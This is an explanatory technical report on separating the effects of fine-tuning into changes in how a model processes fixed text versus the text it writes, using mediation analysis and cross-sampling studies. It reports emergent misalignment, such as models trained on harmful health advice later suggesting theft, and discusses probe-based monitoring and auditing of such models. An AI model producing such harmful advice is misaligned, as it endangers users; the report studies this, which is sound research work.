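# Where the effect of fine-tuning lies: in how a model processes the same text, or in the different text it writes

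## What the question asks

Fine-tuning is further training of a working language model, either on chosen examples or with rewards for chosen behaviour. Developers use it to give a model a tone, a skill or a set of rules, but it sometimes changes more than they intended. In one much-studied case, a model is trained on harmful answers to health questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) uses 7,049 such answers, with a matched set of good answers as a control. In an example from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a parent asks about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, and the answer recommends three tablespoons of vinegar in case it was bleach. A model trained on such answers can also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to health. In *Large Language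 Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one such model answered an open-ended question by suggesting stealing from a man "to gain leverage". Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

After its medical training, the model replies differently to the same question than it did before. Giving both versions the question with the same finished answer, and comparing what they compute as they process the text, shows how much of the difference remains when neither chooses the words. The fine-tuned model may process even a harmless answer differently. Or the two models may process any given answer almost identically and differ mainly in which answer they tend to write.

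In this report, the *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if it had already been trained as an assistant. The *fine-tuned model* is the same model after that fine-tuning. Many papers, including Betley and colleagues' paper, use "base model" only for models without any assistant training.

### How a model writes a reply

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, called the *next-token distribution*. The software running the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

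So a model's own words become input, just like the user's question. If the fifth draw gives "steal" when it could have given "talk", the model makes every later prediction with "steal" in its input. Text produced this way is called *generated text*.

A model chooses each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 1, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens. The same model can therefore give two different replies to one prompt, so a difference between two replies is not enough to show that they came from different models. Comparing models requires many samples or the probability distributions themselves.

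### What fine-tuning changes

Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with responses, and the training program adjusts the weights to make each token of the supplied response more probable, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a chain in which a training step modifies the weights, the new weights shift the logits, and the shifted logits alter the next-token distribution. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses itself, and the training program adjusts the weights based on a grader's scores. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) use both methods in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. With either method, only the weights carry over from training into use, so the fine-tuned model has no hidden instruction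 in its prompt and no copy of the training answers to draw on.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. A cheaper method, which many of the experiments on this question use, is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction. Where a layer used to multiply its input x by a weight matrix W₀, it now computes

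h = W₀x + BAx

where B and A are two thin matrices and the product BA has the same shape as W₀. The number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, is the rank, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers; at rank 32, B and A together hold about 262,000. B starts at zero, so at the first training step the model is exactly the base model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues shrank what they had to store for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

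LoRA also suits the comparison because W₀ and BA act on the same input, and removing BA restores the base model exactly. The two models share an architecture and a tokenizer, so if a researcher gives both the same sequence, any difference in the computation comes from BA. Full fine-tuning allows the same comparison but requires two complete sets of weights.

### Reading a model in mid-text

*Teacher forcing* means running a model over a supplied response instead of letting it write its own. At each position the researcher records what the model predicts or computes, then feeds in the next supplied token, even if the model gave it a low probability. *WavAlign* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue models, runs a continuation written by the fine-tuned model through both the fine-tuned and base models, and compares the log-probabilities they give to each token of it. Both models receive *fixed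 text*, meaning that neither chooses any of it during the measurement. The *writer* is whoever wrote the text, and the *reader* is the model that processes it during the measurement. Text is *on-policy* for a reader that wrote it and *off-policy* for any other, so the text in *WavAlign* is on-policy for the fine-tuned model and off-policy for the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning is a form of teacher forcing, because it adjusts the weights to fit responses that the model did not write. When the fine-tuned model generates text, it has to continue its own sentences.

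Most language models are transformers, which compute predictions through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token position. An activation depends on the weights, the token at that position and the tokens before it, but not on later tokens.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property of the text or of the model's state, such as whether a statement is false. It is often just a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and a threshold. Researchers can also measure a property using a direction in activation space. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) runs a model in teacher-forcing mode over altruistic and non-altruistic responses, averages the activations over the tokens of each response, and subtracts one group's mean from the other's. How far a new activation lies along the resulting direction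 can then serve as a score for altruism. Such a score shows that the activations carry information about a trait, but an intervention is needed to determine whether the model uses that information.

The *KV cache* is one place to intervene. In the attention part of a layer, each position produces a key, a value and a query. The layer compares the current query with the keys of earlier positions, and how well they match determines how much of each earlier value flows into the current computation. Past keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, point out that in transformers the cache is the only route by which earlier positions influence later ones. This holds when the tokens are already given. While a model writes, earlier positions also influence later ones by helping to determine the next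 token, which then becomes part of the text.

*Patching* means replacing a model's internal states, or activations, in one run with those from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites chosen activations with the saved ones. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the overwritten activations carried information about the landmark.

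Copying states from a run that shows a behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether those states are sufficient to produce the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether they are necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Classic patching runs one model on two prompts. To study fine-tuning, researchers such as Loos and Eberle run two models on the same prompt and copy states from one into the other.

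### Two routes in one chain

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which can alter a measurement in two ways. First, the model may process the same text differently. The *fixed-text effect* is the change in the measurement when the weights change but the text stays the same. Second, the model may write different text, which then affects everything that follows. The *text-mediated effect* is the change in the measurement when one model's text replaces the other's but the model reading it stays the same. The two effects may not add up to the total change, and the difference is their *interaction*.

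The two routes are compatible explanations of a harmful reply, because any difference in the text the two models write begins with a difference in how they process the same text. Suppose both models receive the same prompt and the same random draws, so that equal distributions would yield equal tokens. They then process the same text for as long as their tokens agree. At the first position where the tokens differ, the text before it is still identical, so only the changed weights can have produced the difference.

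From the next position on, the texts also differ, and fine-tuning acts through both routes. A text-mediated effect therefore starts with a fixed-text effect. If the two models gave equal distributions on every possible text, they would never write differently.

That early difference can still be very small compared with its effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model starts its reply with a certain word 1 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that this word always leads to criminal advice, that no other opening does, and that the two models have identical next-token distributions after any given opening. The fine-tuned model would then give criminal advice thirty times as often. But if both models were teacher-forced on a 200-token reply containing that advice, their log-probabilities would differ by about 3.4 at the first token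 and not at all at the other 199, an average of 0.017 per token. It would therefore be correct to report both that the models barely differ on the same text and that they behave very differently.

### The answer depends on the measurement

An experiment can test how much of fine-tuning's effect on a particular measurement remains when the text is held fixed. This is a narrower question than whether the effect lies in the weights or the text. The measurement has to be specified because instruments differ in what they take as input.

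Researchers usually measure behaviour with a judge, commonly another language model. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the harm in each sampled answer from 0 to 100. In Loos and Eberle's experiments, the judge receives the user's prompt and the model's reply, but no internal states. If such a judge scores the same reply twice, once for each model, the scores must agree apart from noise in the judge itself. Its fixed-text effect is therefore zero by construction, for every behaviour and every kind of fine-tuning. This zero is not evidence that fine-tuning left the processing of text unchanged, because the judge could not have detected such a change.

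A probe takes activations as input, and these depend on both the weights and the text. Its output can change because the reply is about theft, because the altered weights represent an innocent reply differently, or both. Log-probabilities also depend on both the weights and the text. Betley and colleagues tracked misalignment during training by sampling answers and by measuring the log-probability of misaligned choices. Only in the sampled answers could the effects of the model's own earlier words accumulate. Equal probabilities don't guarantee equal activations, since different internal states can produce the same prediction. In the invented example above, a probe might find a large difference at the 199 positions where the predictions agree, or none.

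The answer affects how useful it is to monitor a deployed model through its activations. If a probe raises an alarm only because the reply is visibly harmful, a program that reads the reply could raise the same alarm and would cost less to run. The probe is worth using when it responds to something the words don't show. Fine-tuning may also shift the activations on all text, including harmless text, so that a threshold set on the base model no longer works.

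The question also matters to auditors. Fine-tuning can have side effects, which *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines, and an auditor may not know which prompts would reveal them. Wang and colleagues propose auditing a model's internals for early warning of misbehaviour. If fine-tuning changes how a model processes fixed text, an auditor can compare the original and fine-tuned models on a standard collection of texts without first provoking the bad behaviour. If the change appears only in text that the fine-tuned model has written, the auditor has to let it write at length and in the right situations.

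Claims about a model's character are the easiest to misunderstand. Wang and colleagues describe internal features that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona". Saying that a model has acquired this persona could mean that its new weights put it into a distinctive state whatever it reads, even a polite question it has not yet begun to answer. It could also mean that the model tends to write text that a villain would write, in which case the base model might show much the same activations when run on that text.

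## How to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the text

In ordinary use, each model continues its own text, so comparing the base model's replies with the fine-tuned model's changes both the weights and the text. To separate their effects, a researcher has to create two combinations that never occur in ordinary use, by having the fine-tuned model read the base model's text and the base model read the fine-tuned model's text.

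### Two writers and two readers

The researcher gives both models the same prompts, samples replies from each, and runs each model over both sets of replies. Let Y(reader, writer) stand for the average measurement in one of the four combinations, with B for the base model and F for the fine-tuned model. Y(F, B), for example, is the average when the fine-tuned model reads text that the base model wrote. The effects are then:

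- total effect = Y(F, F) − Y(B, B)
- fixed-text effect = Y(F, B) − Y(B, B)
- text-mediated effect = Y(B, F) − Y(B, B)
- interaction = Y(F, F) − Y(F, B) − Y(B, F) + Y(B, B)

The interaction is zero if changing the reader shifts the measurement by the same amount on both writers' text.

The fixed text can be just the beginning of a reply. The model reading it then writes the rest, and the researcher measures that continuation.

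Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user makes a request that the models should refuse. The base model opens its reply with "Sure" with probability 0.1, and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.6. Otherwise they open with "Sorry". After "Sure", both models comply with probability 0.9. After "Sorry", both change course and comply with probability 0.05. The base model's overall rate of compliance is

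0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135

and the fine-tuned model's is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56

So fine-tuning has made compliance about four times as common. But if the researcher supplies the first word, both models comply 90 per cent of the time after "Sure" and 5 per cent after "Sorry", so the fixed-text effect is zero and the text-mediated effect is the full 0.425.

Now suppose that fine-tuning also made the model more likely to change course after an apology, so that it complies with probability 0.3 after "Sorry". Everything else stays the same. The four combinations give these rates of compliance:

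| | Base model writes the first word | Fine-tuned model writes the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Base model continues | 0.135 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuned model continues | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The total effect is 0.66 − 0.135 = 0.525. The fixed-text effect is 0.36 − 0.135 = 0.225, and the text-mediated effect is still 0.425. These add up to 0.65, which is 0.125 more than the total, so the interaction is −0.125. The interaction is negative because the new weights make a difference only after "Sorry", and the fine-tuned model writes "Sorry" less often.

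### Where the definitions come from

These definitions come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) traces the split between direct and indirect effects to Robins and Greenland, who defined "pure" versions of both in 1992. Pearl later renamed them "natural" effects.

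*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease. The natural direct effect is the change in recovery if patients receive the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the change if they go without the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. In a comparison of two language models, fine-tuning corresponds to the drug and the text to the aspirin.

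For any particular text z, let P_B(z) and P_F(z) be the probabilities that the two models write it, and let m_B(z) and m_F(z) be the measurements when the two models read it. Pearl's formulas for the simplest case then become sums over all possible texts:

- fixed-text effect = Σ P_B(z) × [m_F(z) − m_B(z)]
- text-mediated effect = Σ [P_F(z) − P_B(z)] × m_B(z)

Subtracting both from the total leaves

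- interaction = Σ [P_F(z) − P_B(z)] × [m_F(z) − m_B(z)]

Statisticians call this last quantity the mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term expression for it as above. A text contributes to it only if the two models write it with different probabilities and respond to it differently. In the example, only "Sorry" meets both conditions, and it contributes (0.4 − 0.9) × (0.3 − 0.05) = −0.125.

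The mixed combinations are hard to obtain with patients. To find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment, researchers would have to treat that patient, who would then no longer count as untreated. They therefore have to rely on assumptions, which *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* describes as controversial and often too restrictive for the health sciences. Language models don't pose this problem. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a researcher can run the same input through a model under any intervention and observe every outcome.

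Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to study gender bias in the language model GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 31.5 and 2.4 per cent. They then measured how much of this change passed through particular neurons or attention heads. In their study, the treatment is a change in the prompt and the mediator is a part of the network. The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning, with the change in the weights as the treatment and the text the model writes as the mediator.

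Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not necessarily in other models. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the example, the reverse change is to keep the fine-tuned model's first words but have the base model read them instead of the fine-tuned model. This lowers compliance from 0.66 to 0.56, an effect of −0.10, so the total effect is 0.425 − (−0.10) = 0.525.

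In Vig and colleagues' experiments on attention heads, the direct and indirect effects came close to adding up to the total effect. They had not expected this of such a non-linear model, and they show that it requires the additional condition of no interaction. When they treated all the neurons together as the mediator, the direct effect was zero by definition, because no other path was left.

### From single tokens to whole replies

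A real reply involves hundreds of token choices, so small differences between two models have many chances to make their texts diverge. Suppose the two models receive the same random draws and have a 1 per cent chance of choosing different tokens at each position where their texts still match. The chance that the texts still match after 200 tokens is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, and half of the pairs would differ by the 69th token. This calculation assumes the same risk at every position and counts every difference, including one between two synonyms.

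An exact version of the calculation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To find the divergence of model p from model q, a researcher takes replies that p writes, divides the probability p gives each reply by the probability q gives it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

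A model's probability for a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, including the token that ends the reply. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and taking the average gives the chain rule:

KL(p, q) = Σₙ average over text written by p of KL(p's distribution for token n, q's distribution for token n)

Each term compares the two models on the same preceding text, so the divergence between whole replies consists entirely of fixed-text differences. The text still matters because the average is taken over text that p writes, which determines which comparisons occur and how often. If the divergence averaged 0.01 per token, it would be 2 over 200-token replies.

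In the second version of the example, the first word contributes 0.75 to the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model. If we treat the rest of the reply as a single choice between complying and refusing, the divergence after "Sorry" is 0.32. The fine-tuned model opens with "Sorry" 40 per cent of the time, so this adds 0.13, for a total of 0.88. The divergence in the opposite direction, with the base model as the writer, is 0.73.

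*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses the chain rule to improve estimates of this quantity. The usual method samples replies from p and averages the log-ratios for the tokens that p chose. Its estimates are noisy and can be negative, although the true value cannot. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position of the sampled replies. They prove that the new estimate has the same expected value as the old one and no greater variance. They tested it on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning the model to write positive film reviews, and it was the most stable of the methods they compared.

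The KL divergence counts all differences alike, whether or not they affect the behaviour of interest. The performance difference lemma, a result from reinforcement learning, instead concerns differences in a chosen score, which could be 1 for a reply that complies and 0 for one that refuses. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves the lemma for any two policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

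The lemma relies on a quantity called the advantage. Take some unfinished text and suppose that the base model will complete it. Its expected score from that point is the value of the text. The advantage of a token is the change in this value when that token comes next. Kakade and Langford treat processes without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. For replies of limited length, the version in *Performance Difference Lemma*, a short teaching note, applies:

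fine-tuned model's average score − base model's average score = Σₜ average over text written by F of the base model's advantage for token t

The proof follows the value through a single reply by the fine-tuned model. Before the first token, the value is the base model's average score on the prompt. After the last token, the reply is complete, so the value is its actual score. Each token's advantage is the change in value when that token is added, so the advantages add up to the reply's score minus the base model's average. Averaging over the fine-tuned model's replies gives the lemma.

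In the example, the value starts at 0.135. "Sure" raises it to 0.9, an advantage of 0.765, and "Sorry" lowers it to 0.05, an advantage of −0.085. Averaging these advantages over the fine-tuned model's first words gives 0.6 × 0.765 − 0.4 × 0.085 = 0.425. In the second version, the fine-tuned model's continuations after "Sorry" add another 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The two parts add up to the total of 0.525 without an interaction term, because the lemma measures the effect of the new weights on the fine-tuned model's text, where it is 0.10, rather than on the base model's text, where it was 0.225.

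Kakade and Langford use the lemma to warn of a problem they call measure mismatch. When a policy changes only slightly, averaging advantages over the states that the old policy visits predicts the gain well. When the change is large, the average has to be taken over the states that the new policy visits, where advantages may be large even if they are small in the states that the old policy visits. Comparing two models on the base model's text can miss large differences in the same way.

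Work on imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert from recordings, shows how large the gap can become. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) trained such systems to play a racing game and a Mario game. The recordings contain only situations that the expert got into, but a mistake may put the learner in a situation the expert never met, where it is likely to make more mistakes. They prove a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length, so a learner that errs at a rate of ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own.

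*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem by Kääriäinen in which this kind of growth occurs. The learner predicts each output from the previous one. If it errs once in 1,000 predictions when given the correct previous output, then by the paper's formula it makes about 18 mistakes in a sequence of 200 when it uses its own outputs. Without compounding, it would make 0.2. The formula corresponds to a case where a mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels it.

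The quadratic bound is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also show that if ε is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra loss over T steps is at most uTε. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T.

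In the case of fine-tuning, the base model takes the place of the expert, and any token where the fine-tuned model departs from it counts as an error. Even if the fine-tuned model rarely departs from the base model on the base model's text, the two can write very different replies. How different the replies become depends on whether the text tends to return to its earlier course after a departure, as it might after an unusual synonym, or stays on the new one, as it usually does after "Sure" in the example. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a language model samples from many acceptable tokens and many departures therefore have no consequences.

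### Choices that change the answer

The size of the fixed-text effect depends on which text the researcher fixes. In the second version of the example, the fixed text could be any of four things:

- "Sure" for every reply: the effect is 0
- "Sorry" for every reply: the effect is 0.25
- first words in the base model's proportions: the effect is 0.225
- first words in the fine-tuned model's proportions: the effect is 0.10

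All four figures are correct, but they measure different effects. Pearl calls an effect "controlled" if the mediator is fixed at one value for everyone, as in the first two cases. Comparing both models on the same standard text gives a controlled effect. The third figure is the natural direct effect, because the text varies as it did before fine-tuning.

Researchers often hold the fine-tuned model's text fixed instead. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers by running both over responses the trained model had written. They chose these responses to find out how the base model would have to change to imitate the trained one. They also swapped single tokens between the models during generation. The comparison on fixed responses corresponds to the fourth figure in the list, and there is no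 reason to expect it to match the third.

Comparing the two models only on the base model's text can miss the effect of fine-tuning entirely. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is the drug's effect without aspirin, which is zero. Similarly, suppose that a fine-tuned model begins every reply with a code word that the base model never writes. The fine-tuned model complies 80 per cent of the time after the code word and 10 per cent of the time after any other beginning. The base model complies 10 per cent of the time after any beginning, including the code word. The fixed-text and text-mediated effects are then both zero, and the whole increase of 70 percentage points is interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated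 interaction*, note that statistical analyses often treat this term as a nuisance, and argue that it can carry important information.

The size of the fixed-text effect also depends on how much text is fixed. In the second version of the example, the effect is the whole 0.525 when only the prompt is fixed, 0.225 when the first word of the reply is fixed too, and zero when the complete reply is fixed and given to a judge. Researchers who report a small fixed-text effect therefore have to specify how much of the reply they supplied.

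Mixed combinations can also give a model text that it would almost never produce itself. A difference between the readers may then come partly from how each handles unfamiliar text. In the Qwen Pilot Team's comparison with supervised fine-tuning, the base model was often uncertain at the positions where the two models disagreed most. The team note that this may be partly because the supervised model's responses are less predictable to the base model. In the code-word example, the base model has to read a word that it never writes. Having both models read the base model's text would move the problem to the other reader, and text from a third source may be unfamiliar to both. Running all four combinations doesn't remove the unfamiliarity, but it shows whether the difference between the readers depends on which model wrote the text.

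A large interaction also undermines statements such as "40 per cent of the effect is due to the weights". In the second version of the example, the fixed-text effect is 43 per cent of the total and the text-mediated effect is 81 per cent, so they add up to 124 per cent. If the researcher measures the effect of the weights using the fine-tuned model's text instead, the weights' share falls from 43 to 19 per cent. Part of the change depends on the weights and the text together, so neither figure is the true share. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, written for clinical researchers, warns that studying mediation and interaction separately gives inaccurate estimates when one variable is involved in both, as the text is here.

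Detecting an interaction takes more data than measuring a single rate, because the estimate combines the sampling error of four averages. With 1,000 independently sampled replies for each of the four combinations in the example, the interaction of −0.125 would have a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish it from zero. With 100 replies for each, the standard error would be about 0.09, and a researcher could easily conclude that the two effects add up with no interaction.

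## Next-token predictions on the same text, and swapping tokens between models

The most direct way to measure the effect of fine-tuning on fixed text is to teacher-force both models on the same response and compare their next-token distributions at each position. This shows where fine-tuning changed the predictions and by how much, but not which changes matter for behaviour. Researchers have therefore added a second kind of experiment, in which one model writes and the other occasionally chooses a token for it.

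### Which tokens shift after assistant training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models, which are only pre-trained on general text, with versions that developers had further trained as assistants. The assistant model first answered each question by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The researchers then gave the base model the question and the answer up to each position, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

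They tested this on 1,000 questions with Llama-2-7b and its chat version. 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted, and 92.2 per cent were either unshifted or marginal. Across three pairs of models, they put the shifted share at 5 to 7 per cent, though the Llama figures imply nearly 8.

The shifted tokens were mostly words that concern manner, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "sorry". In one answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the details of its weight and length were all unshifted. The two models' predictions also grew closer as the answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the trained model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and near the end the base model's probability for it could be close to 1. Similarly, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens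 of a reply.

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training and that training it as an assistant mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Zhou and colleagues had proposed the hypothesis earlier in 2023, after fine-tuning a model called LIMA on only 1,000 examples.

If that is right, suitable text should be able to replace much of the training. Lin and colleagues tested this with a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, containing instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style. OpenAI's models scored the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with the prompt, compared with 4.47 for the chat version. Mistral-7b averaged 4.63 with the prompt, compared with 4.44 for the developer's fine-tuned version. So on these scores,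 text can do most of what this training did. But the fine-tuned model would not have written this prompt, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning itself works through the text the model writes.

The ranking method also misses changes in probability that leave the same token ranked first. If the base model already ranks a token first and fine-tuning raises its probability from 0.35 to 0.99, the position counts as unshifted, although the two models would behave quite differently when sampling. Even 77.7 per cent agreement leaves about 45 positions in a 200-token answer where the base model's first choice was a different token.

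The agreement late in an answer also depends on the opening that the trained model wrote. Without that opening, an untuned model may repeat the question or make up new ones, as Lin and colleagues point out. Their results at late positions show that the base model can continue an assistant's answer, but not that it can start one.

A count of shifted positions also gives a "No" the same weight as a "However", even though some tokens matter more than others. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the fine-tuned Mistral model began its answer with "No", while the base model with the prompt correctly named Meta.

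The case that fine-tuning is superficial was always weaker for reasoning. Lin and colleagues advised that coding and mathematics might still need fine-tuning, and *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than style. The share of positions that shift also depends heavily on the training method. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same ranking to models trained on reasoning data and found that 5.5 per cent of positions shifted after supervised fine-tuning, close to the figures for assistants, but only 0.2 per cent after reinforcement learning.

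### Divergence after reinforcement learning

The Qwen Pilot Team's study, *Sparse but Critical*, replaces ranks with a measure that uses the probabilities. At each position, it averages the two models' next-token distributions into a mixture M, and computes the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

JS = ½ KL(base model, M) + ½ KL(fine-tuned model, M)

The JS divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it treats the two models symmetrically and stays finite when one of them gives a token zero probability. The team call a position high-divergence if its JS divergence is above 0.1. If only two tokens are possible, the divergence is about 0.1 when the base model gives them probabilities of 72% and 28% and the fine-tuned model gives them 28% and 72%.

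The main experiments use Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Both training recipes build on GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and makes the tokens of the better answers more probable. SimpleRL keeps the model fairly close to the original, while DAPO has no penalty for moving away from it and allows larger increases in a token's probability at each update. The test problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 32 responses sampled for each.

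On the fine-tuned models' own responses, the JS divergence was near zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL. The team computed these figures on truncated distributions, which keep only the most probable tokens up to a total probability of 70 per cent, because they sampled responses with the same truncation. Truncation can hide changes. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.75 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.99, both truncated distributions contain only that token and the divergence is zero. If there were only one other possible token, the divergence between the full distributions would be about 0.08. The team therefore repeated the measurement on estimates of the full distributions, and most positions still showed almost no divergence.

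Averaged over many responses, divergence was highest at the beginning, fell in the middle and rose a little towards the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. In any one response, high values can appear anywhere. High-divergence tokens included function words, words used in reasoning and some fragments of equations, while low-divergence tokens were mostly numerals and operators. But the word alone is a poor predictor of divergence. For example, "the" was among the most frequent high-divergence tokens, yet most occurrences of it had low divergence.

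Even at high-divergence positions, the fine-tuned model's top choice was usually a token that the base model also ranked highly. It was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 per cent of DAPO's top choices at these positions had a base-model probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. The team describe this as selection among plausible tokens rather than invention, but add that the rare exceptions may matter for reasoning.

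The team also used supervised fine-tuning to train the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, another company's reasoning model. This produced larger and much more frequent divergences, which stayed elevated throughout the response. So fine-tuning does not always produce sparse changes.

It is harder to say how much of this contrast is due to the training method. Each fine-tuned model wrote the responses for its own comparison, so the text differed as well as the weights. Supervised training also changed the weights more than reinforcement learning did. With the same amount of data and number of steps, the relative change was about 2.4 times as large for the 32-billion-parameter model and about seven times as large for a 7-billion-parameter model. Less supervised training might have produced a sparser pattern.

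Even sparse differences add up over a whole reply, by the chain rule. In a DAPO response of several thousand tokens, the remaining 17 per cent is several hundred positions.

### How cross-sampling works

To find out whether the divergent positions account for the better results, the Qwen Pilot Team let the two models write together. One model, the *primary policy*, writes by default. The other, the *intervention policy*, takes over for a single token whenever the two disagree strongly. At each step:

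1. Both models read the text so far, and the program computes the JS divergence between their next-token distributions.
2. If the divergence is above a chosen threshold, the intervention policy supplies the next token. Otherwise the primary policy does.
3. The program adds the token to the text, and both models read the longer text, until the response ends or reaches 8,000 tokens.

A *budget* can limit the number of interventions. Once the intervention policy has used it up, the primary policy finishes the response alone, however much the models disagree.

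In forward cross-sampling, the base model is the primary policy and the fine-tuned model intervenes; reverse cross-sampling swaps these roles. An intervention doesn't always change the text, because the two models may draw the same token. In the forward runs with SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the fine-tuned model supplied about 75 tokens per response, of which 38 differed from the base model's token. The table counts only the tokens that differed.

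| Test and fine-tuning method | Primary policy | Its accuracy alone | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base model | 8.2% | 38 (3.9%) | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Fine-tuned model | 25.5% | 29 (5.0%) | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base model | 8.2% | 280 (7.8%) | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Fine-tuned model | 44.8% | 173 (10.1%) | under 8.5% |
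| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base model | 5.3% | 13 (1.5%) | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Fine-tuned model | 12.7% | 31 (4.7%) | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base model | 5.0% | 230 (6.5%) | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Fine-tuned model | 32.0% | 181 (9.9%) | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, replacing 38 tokens per response with tokens from the SimpleRL model is enough to triple the base model's accuracy, and replacing 29 of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the base model's undoes the whole gain. DAPO improves the model more, and reproducing or undoing its gain takes more tokens, but no more than about a tenth of the response. The thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1, so comparisons between rows are rough.

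On AIME 2025, the mixture of the two models scored slightly higher than the SimpleRL model alone, at over 14 per cent against 12.7 per cent. The team suggest that the mixture may avoid some of the fine-tuned model's failures. With 30 problems and 32 responses to each, a gap this small could also be due to chance.

The swapped tokens were usually unremarkable, and a reader would often have accepted either choice. But their positions mattered. When the DAPO model supplied tokens at random positions, accuracy rose much more slowly as the number of supplied tokens increased.

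### What follows from the swaps

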